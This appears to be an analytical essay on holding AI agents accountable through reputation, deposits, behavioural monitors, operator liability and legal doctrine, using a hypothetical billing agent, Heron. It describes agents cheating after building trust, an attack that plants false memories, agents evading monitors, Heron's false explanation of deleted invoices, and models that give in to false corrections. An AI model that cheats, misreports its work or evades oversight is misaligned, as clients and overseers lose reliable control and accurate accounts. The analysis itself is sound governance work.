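| Losing reputation is costly to the agent | Punishment may leave no lasting effect on it |
| A new identity is expensive | The operator can start another copy in seconds |
| Others learn from its punishment | Each copy works in its own context and may never hear of it |

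They describe three ways to exploit this. Heron's operator could switch to a cheaper model and keep the old ratings. The operator could also drop the name after a scandal and restart the same software as Egret. Or a rival could copy Heron's behaviour, modify the copy, and profit from its resemblance to Heron, which clients trust.

Software also speeds up the old fraud of building a good record on small jobs, then using it to win a large job and cheat on it. An agent could complete thousands of tiny jobs honestly in a few hours. In Gatta and colleagues' model, this would quickly bring it to the point where cheating is profitable. Clients can protect themselves by weighting ratings by job value, so that a thousand $1 jobs are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a $10,000 one.

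Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. They argue that the agent's case is worse because the person's personality states at least share a body.

The eight conditions vary in importance, and most are matters of degree. A restaurant can change its chef without changing its name, but its reviews remain useful as long as the owner has something to lose. Hu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a corporation's reputation ultimately rests on people, since shareholders can lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs. This seems right, but most commercial agents today also have operators who profit from them, so the reply suggests that clients should rate those operators.

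### Rating the operator

If the firm that runs Heron must put its own name on every agent it offers, renaming Heron doesn't help the firm escape a bad record. It also doesn't matter whether Heron remembers being punished, because the firm loses business and decides what to change.

Using one name for many agents also makes cheating more expensive. Suppose the operator runs ten agents like the one in the opening example, and rebuilding takes only two periods. If the operator cheats with one agent, it still gains $50 but forfeits $11.70 on each of the ten, or $117 in total. If it can cheat with all ten at once, this no longer deters it, because it would gain $500 and still forfeit only $117.

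Operators can change their names too, although setting up a new company generally costs more than restarting a program. Friedman and Resnick propose a way to prevent such changes without making identities public. An intermediary gives each person at most one certified pseudonym for each market, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym the person received. Clients can then refuse to trust anyone without a certificate. In an agent market, the intermediary would have to certify the people or firms behind the agents, since it couldn't tell a new agent from a fresh copy of an old one.

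Hu and colleagues accept that holding an agent's operator accountable works when a client can identify the operator, as with most commercial services today. They expect accountability to become harder as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the end of the chain may neither understand nor control what happened. Some agents may have no operator, such as those created by other agents or those that keep running after their owners abandon them.

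Despite these limits, a client can choose which agents to hire. The billing firm could require the agent that signs the contract to have a known operator, and make that operator answer for any subcontractors' mistakes. Whether the operator would deserve the blame for those mistakes is a separate question.

### Rating a fixed configuration

Reputation could also attach to an exact combination of model, instructions, tools and memory. Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Like remote attestation, this would reveal a switch to a cheaper model.

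A configuration's record can help a client predict how it will perform, but the operator collects the fees. If clients avoid a configuration because it cheated, the operator can deploy another. The record therefore deters cheating only if it also affects the operator.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how fine-grained the binding should be. If every note that Heron writes counts as a change, Heron loses its reputation after each job. But if notes don't count, an attacker can plant a false one that changes Heron's behaviour while its reputation stays intact. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that inserted false memories into agents with 98.2% success just by sending them queries.

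A complete reset also discourages useful updates. An operator that fixed a bug every week would never have more than a week's record. It might be better to keep the ratings after a small change but reduce their maturity, so that clients entrust the agent with less until it has done more work. Somebody would still have to judge which changes are small, and a single new sentence in an agent's instructions can matter more than a new model.

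### Relying on a deposit

A deposit can deter cheating even if the agent has no history. In the opening example, an agent that could rebuild its reputation in two periods would gain $50 by cheating and forfeit $11.70. A deposit of more than $38.30 would make cheating unprofitable, provided the agent loses the deposit whenever it cheats. A deposit can also reveal which agents expect to succeed, though this example doesn't depend on that.

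Hu and colleagues concede that a large enough deposit could make false identities unprofitable, but object that it replaces reputation with economic regulation and doesn't solve the problems caused by changes in an agent's parts, personas and memory. A client who only wants to avoid theft has little reason to care whether reputation or a deposit prevents it. But the client can't learn from a deposit how well an honest agent works. A deposit also doesn't deter an outsider from hijacking the agent, since the outsider loses nothing, though it does give the owner a reason to guard against hijacking.

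Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents without money could borrow against their reputation. They would create their own identities, build up competence scores and risk losing those scores if they defaulted. Others could also issue lasting records of an agent's misconduct.

However, reputation is poor collateral because a lender can't recover money by damaging an agent's score, as it could by selling a seized house. The threat of damage is also limited by what it would cost the agent to rebuild its score. If rebuilding takes two periods, the agent in the example is risking only $11.70. Records of misconduct don't fix this when agents issue their own identities, because the records stay with the discarded name.

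### Whether a sanction has to hurt

Xu says an agent cannot be "shamed" into compliance. Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that reputation requires an agent to experience losing it as harmful. They cite evidence that social exclusion activates a brain region involved in physical pain. They also imagine sending an agent to a "virtual jail" by writing in its context that it has been punished. The agent might express remorse and promise to reform, but it would lose the lesson when its context was reset.

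In the economic argument, a penalty deters an agent if expecting it changes the agent's choice. The players in Friedman and Resnick's model only need to compare payoffs. A program that calculates that cheating would gain $50 and cost $77, and therefore stays honest, is deterred whether or not it feels anything. Pain may explain why people care about their reputations, but the economic argument doesn't require it.

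Language models don't do this reliably. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models playing repeated games followed their prompts rather than learning stable strategies from experience. But in the contract experiment described earlier, some models responded to their losses within a session. To respond in later sessions, they would need notes about what happened or further training.

Hu and colleagues reply that notes are a poor substitute for learning because operators can erase them and attackers can alter them. They also argue that a model that kept learning from experience might remember its punishments better, but its behaviour would keep changing, so its record would be a worse guide to its future behaviour. Both points are good reasons not to rely on the agent's own memory, but the operator can also respond by retraining or replacing Heron. The next client then gets better work,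 even if this doesn't reform Heron morally.

Bad ratings can protect clients even when neither the agent nor the operator responds to them, because an agent that nobody hires can't harm any clients. This protection fails if the agent can return under a new name, so easily replaced names are a more serious problem for reputation than the absence of pain.

### Constraining conduct in advance

Hu and colleagues conclude that governance should use what they call behavioural harnesses instead of relying on punishment. They propose binding an agent's identity to its configuration and using software to continuously compare what the agent does with what its operator has declared it will do. If the agent departed from that declaration, the system would automatically restrict, isolate or shut it down.

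For the billing job, the firm could give Heron a copy of the old records and withhold permission to delete the originals. A monitor could stop Heron from sending files to an unapproved address or changing more than a set number of accounts at once. These rules would work even if Heron had a new name and no memory, and the risk of losing business didn't affect its behavior. They are clearly better than reputation for preventing a single disastrous act, since a bad review can't restore deleted records.

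The proposal is untested as a whole, and Hu and colleagues present it as a change of direction rather than a finished design. They expect an arms race between monitors that look for sudden changes in behaviour and agents that evade them. Someone also has to run the monitor and decide what counts as a violation, and clients will want to know whether that party has been reliable.

A rule against deleting files is also much easier to write than a rule against mediocre work. Heron could stay within all its permissions and still put hundreds of payments in the wrong accounts. A monitor could catch this only by checking the entries, which might require redoing much of the job. The firm would still want to know how often Heron had got such entries right for other clients, and whether the same software would do the work this time.

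## Whether an agent that can explain itself can be held responsible

Suppose an agent called Heron promises to keep every invoice when it moves a firm's records, and 400 go missing. When the firm asks why, Heron says it couldn't read the originals because they were damaged. The firm believes this, wipes the old system and pays $8,000 to rebuild the invoices from paper. Later, someone reads Heron's log and finds that the originals were fine. Heron had read all 400 and dropped them as duplicates because their numbers matched those of invoices from another branch. If the firm had known this before it wiped the old system, it could have imported them again for $200.

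The firm may want to know who caused the loss, who must answer for it and who pays. These may be different parties. Heron's deletion was a cause, but so was the operator's instruction to remove duplicates, if there was one. An insurer may pay for a loss that it did not cause and does not have to explain. A thing can also cause harm without being answerable for it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that the right response to a faulty thermostat is to repair it, not to condemn it.

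A self-model could help find the cause if it recorded which rule Heron applied to each record. But language models' explanations often leave out what influenced their output, so the firm should treat Heron's account as a lead and check it by rerunning the job with different invoice numbers. A self-model doesn't directly help with payment, because an agent without money can't pay. A self-model matters most to whether Heron can answer for what it did.

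### Recognising an act as one's own

An agent is answerable if others can demand reasons from it and it can respond by explaining, correcting itself or accepting blame. To answer for the missing invoices, Heron would have to:

1. recognise the deletion as its own act;
2. state the norm it was following, which was to remove duplicates;
3. notice that this conflicted with its promise to keep every invoice;
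4. change how it handles matching numbers, and stick to the change on later jobs.

Every step uses information about Heron. Without the first step, Heron, like Perry's shopper, would not realize that it was causing the problem. It could agree that whoever deleted the invoices was careless and still keep deleting them.

*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) divides answerability into six capacities. The agent must guide itself by the norms of the practice it is taking part in, commit itself to claims about what is true, and preserve those commitments over time. It must also notice when new evidence conflicts with them, revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and give others an account of all this when asked.

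Rousse doesn't think that accurate information about oneself is enough for responsibility. People can also make up their minds, which is different from accurately reporting what is in them. Someone who says "I'm going to lose my temper" is making a prediction, not a promise. Similarly, even a perfectly calibrated forecast that Heron will probably do the last checks doesn't commit it to doing them.

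Rousse concludes that current language models are clearly not answerable. A model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" may only be saying what suits the conversation, and models often accept a correction when their original answer was right. The firm can test for this by accusing Heron of a mistake it didn't make. If Heron apologises for that too, the firm can learn very little from its apology for the invoices. Rousse adds that what a model learns in one conversation is normally lost before the next, and that retraining, rollback to earlier versions and parallel copies leave no single lasting subject to own a commitment.

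The objection about memory applies more to the weights than to the whole system, because an operator could give Heron a permanent list of its promises and a routine that compares them with its log. Rousse would still want the error to be Heron's reason for revising a claim, not only the cause of the revision. But a client could reasonably settle for a system that reliably corrected its real mistakes and rejected false accusations, since it is hard to think of a test that would show it lacked such reasons.

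Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, argues that no program can take even the first of the four steps. On his account, Jill shouldn't trust Jack just because he has done a task every time she asked, since he may have done it only when he felt like it. For Jill to trust him, Jack must be responsible for the task and know that he is. Buechner argues that a program could know that the agent fitting some description D is responsible, but not that it is itself that agent. Giving it the equation "me = D" wouldn't help, he says, because it doesn't understand "me".

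He holds, following an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, that understanding "I" requires direct acquaintance with one's own self. He doesn't mean acquaintance with a stored life history, since people with total amnesia still know that they are the ones who have forgotten. So better notes wouldn't give Heron a self.

Some robots already identify their own bodies and use that information to control them, and a program could similarly connect "Heron" in a log to its own next action. Buechner could reply that the program uses the connection without understanding it. His argument that no program can have a self is hard to assess because he leaves it to a forthcoming book. His practical recommendation is easier to accept. He says people can trust an artificial agent as a surrogate for the human actors in an institution, and that it is rational to withhold trust when the agent isn't a proper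 surrogate for anyone. The firm would then trust Heron roughly as much as it trusts the company behind it.

### Commitments that hold under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein thinks an observer can find out whether a system has commitments without settling whether it has beliefs or experiences. People committed to a norm sometimes break it, but they accept criticism and try to do better. A system that follows a norm only when doing so is easy conforms to the norm without being committed to it.

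His test is to change the system's limits and see whether it still does the best it can within the new ones. He calls this ability meta-reflection. Suppose Heron's operator halves its computing budget. If Heron merely conforms, it may run its usual check until the budget runs out and leave half the records unchecked. If it is committed, it will look for a check that needs less computing and still covers them all. With a larger budget, it should check more thoroughly.

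In one of his examples, GPT-3 might agree and apologise when a user told it that 3 + 3 was 7, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He counts GPT-4's refusal to change its answer as a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. In contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when users asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another.

The test can also identify which norm a system is committed to. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on an island. One thinks this is wrong and might resist with more willpower. The other thinks veganism has an exception for survival, so more willpower would change nothing. The same test applies to Heron's deletions. If Heron would have kept the invoices given more time to compare them, it was trying to keep every invoice and failed. If more time would have made no difference, it may have been following a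 rule with an exception for apparent duplicates.

Commitments come in degrees. One is stronger than another if it fails under only some of the conditions that make the other fail. Suppose Heron skips checks only when it is short of time, while a rival skips them then and also when the client offers a bonus for speed. Heron is more committed to checking. If the rival skips checks only when offered the bonus, neither agent is more committed than the other.

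Whether an agent deserves blame for a failure depends on the limitation that caused it, and mainly on whether the agent could have improved. Fleig-Goldstein illustrates this with a driver who misses a change in the speed limit.

| Kind of limit | The driver | A comparable case for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable: wrong, but not blameworthy | Another car was passing dangerously at that moment | The two invoices looked identical in every field |
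| Forgivable: wrong and blameworthy | The driver was upset about work, and deserves a ticket | The branch codes differed, and Heron could have compared them |
| Undermines competence: wrong, but the agent isn't accountable | The driver was drunk, does it twice more, and should lose the licence | Heron keeps deleting such invoices after repeated corrections |

The last row implies that an agent that can't be brought to improve isn't blameworthy, because it lacks the capacity that blame requires. He accepts this odd consequence. Other people may still exclude or confine the agent, but only because it is incompetent.

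Meta-reflection gives less support than it first appears to the idea that responsibility requires a self-model. Fleig-Goldstein allows that a stream finding its way around obstacles has a very weak commitment to flowing downhill, even though it has no model of itself. A self-model matters for the stronger commitments on which he bases accountability. To apologise at the right times, for instance, an agent must recognise when it has made an error relative to its own stated aims.

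He also overstates what the test can show. He says that observing meta-reflection proves a system has at least a limited commitment, whereas asking the system what it is committed to gives only weak evidence about something hidden. But the observer has to judge whether the change made the task harder and whether the system's response was the best available, and can be wrong about either.

### Who decides that an agent is responsible

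Fisher (2025), in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, denies that AI agents are really accountable but thinks it can be useful to pretend that they are. Children playing "the floor is lava" jump from cushion to cushion without having to believe in the lava. In the same way, an AI agent can be responsible "according to the fiction". The agent's developers write the fiction, and they can instead specify that the agent is not responsible and name the developer, deployer or user who is.

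His most practical example is a psychiatrist who prescribes the wrong drug on an AI agent's advice. The psychiatrist didn't make the recommendation and the agent can't bear blame as a person would, so it may seem that nobody is responsible. If everyone understands from the start that the agent is a fictional provider of care, the psychiatrist and the health system can take responsibility for what it recommends. This would work, but mainly because responsibility is explicitly assigned, which a contract could do without any fiction.

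The fiction is riskier when it makes the agent responsible, because developers have an obvious interest in blaming the software. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, call a related practice "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do by treating the products as legal persons.

Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is something an individual has more or less of. Drawing on anthropology, they argue that a thing becomes an agent when others treat it as accountable. This involves three things: praising or blaming it and expecting reasons from it, accepting that it has a right to do certain things, and holding it to duties. They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that only one included any of the three. They compare accountability to a licence, which an authority can grant for a limited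 purpose and take back, as California has done with self-driving cars.

This explains why a fluent explanation doesn't make Heron answerable. Anyone can get an explanation from a language model, and Timaite and Castelle doubt that such explanations have much to do with the output they are meant to explain. Heron becomes answerable only when someone is entitled to demand a better account and can act if Heron doesn't give one.

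Accountability may require other people's recognition, but they need a reason to give it, and a licence shouldn't depend only on what people are willing to grant. California's regulators presumably care whether the cars can stop. Timaite and Castelle themselves say that blaming a present-day model seems strange because it doesn't keep learning from what happens to it, which is a fact about the model.

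### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Applied to Heron's false explanation, these views give different verdicts.

| View | Is it a failure of answerability? | Who should answer to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Rousse | Yes, Heron gives an account without having a commitment to stand behind | People, who shouldn't hand their responsibility to a system that can't own its mistakes |
| Fleig-Goldstein | That depends on why Heron said it, and on whether it corrects itself after seeing the log | Heron, if its commitments are strong enough, and otherwise its human supervisors |
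| Buechner | No, since Heron could never have known that the act was its own | The people for whom it is a surrogate |
| Fisher | Only according to the fiction | Whoever the fiction names |
| Timaite and Castelle | Only if others already hold Heron to account | The company, until they do |

Some of the disagreement is about facts. In Fleig-Goldstein's example, GPT-4 stands by a correct answer, while Rousse says that current models are extraordinarily easy to sway. Both rely on brief illustrations, and experiments on newer models could measure how often models stand by correct answers and how often they give in. Buechner's claim is harder to test, because he allows that a program could use "I" in sentences without understanding it.

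The rest of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what responsibility is for. Rousse and Fleig-Goldstein ask which agents can take part in practices where people criticise one another and expect improvement. Fisher wants someone to be assigned responsibility for every harm, and Timaite and Castelle want to stop companies from shifting blame to their products. An agent could meet one of these needs and not another. Heron might correct its errors reliably enough to work with little supervision but have no money to compensate anyone.

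*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person: agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. Self-awareness includes knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection, and the ability to examine and change one's own aims. Ward found the evidence on existing systems inconclusive and knew of no attempt to test whether they can examine their aims in this way.

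If a system did meet these conditions, people would have to ask what they owed it as well as what it owed them. Ward suggests that trying to control such a system might be unethical. Being able to reconsider its aims would make the system better able to accept criticism, but also less convenient to employ, because it might decide not to keep the firm's invoices.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which a company tried to distance itself from its chatbot's statements. According to Hong and Foster, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website in November 2022 to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a death in the family. A chatbot told him customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. Business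 Law Today reports that Air Canada later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In one of the two passages that Low (2024) picks out as key, the tribunal criticized the airline for not explaining why. It took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the website.

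Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*, reports. The law firm Lerners lists what the tribunal found in order to reach this result:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement, made through the chatbot, was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
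- Moffatt relied on the statement.
- He lost money as a result.

The airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. None of the findings is about whether the chatbot understood, believed or could justify what it said.

The same reasoning would fit Heron's false explanation. The deletion alone would have cost the firm $200. The firm lost the other $7,800 because it believed that the originals were damaged. To recover that money under the tribunal's test, the firm would need to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, that the operator was careless about the accuracy of Heron's reports, and that the firm relied on this one. The claim wouldn't depend on whether Heron was lying. The firm could also require a contract in which the operator pays for lost invoices whatever the cause. It would then be paid without needing an explanation from Heron,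 though it would still want a true one to help prevent another loss.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak guide to what other courts will do. Hedley (2024), a legal academic, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024) sees it as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. The chatbot in the case also had one obvious owner and only gave information. An agent that hires other agents and handles money could make it much harder to tell whose carelessness caused a loss.

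### Which agent did it

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a way for the law to deal with AI agents without deciding whether they are persons. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, their approach separates status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). The law could then treat Heron's conduct as that of its developer, its operator, the company that built it into a product, or its user, without giving Heron any rights or duties. Criminal law is harder to apply because it often requires a guilty mind. One possibility Gervais and Nay discuss is to look for recklessness in the decision to deploy the system.

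This still leaves the problem of identifying the system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law has to determine which AI acted before anyone can be held accountable. This is difficult because AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs* also points out that what looks like a single agent is often already a group of instances running on several models.

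What counts as one agent can change how strict a rule is. Suppose a regulator bans any agent that loses a client's records three times. If each running copy counts as a separate agent, an operator with 1,000 copies can have 2,000 failures without any copy being banned. If all copies with the same weights count as one agent, the third failure anywhere bans every copy, including those that careful operators run with better instructions.

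Responsibility is also harder to assign when work passes between companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the emerging rules on liability assume a single agent, while developers are already building systems in which one agent divides a request among specialised agents, often from other companies. Suppose Heron had used another company's agent to read the old files, and that agent had reported them as damaged. Heron's explanation would still be false, but Heron would have passed on what it was told. The firm would have to find out which company's agent made the mistake, unless its contract made Heron's operator responsible for both agents.

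CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed legal entity, the A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. The argument for it is that AI agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals. If they hold those resources through an A-corp, a court can seize the resources without working out which copy of an agent did the damage.

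This gives the firm somebody to sue, but an A-corp can pay only what it has. Suppose each job carries a 2% risk of an $8,000 loss, and an extra $50 check would cut the risk to 1%. An operator that has to pay for the whole loss would save an average of $80 by running the check, which is more than the check costs. An A-corp with $2,000 in assets, whose owners don't have to make up the difference, would save only $20, so it is better off skipping the check. The check is worth its cost only if the A-corp has more than $5,000 to lose. A-corps would therefore need a minimum amount of capital or compulsory insurance, and the amount should depend on how much damage their agents can do.
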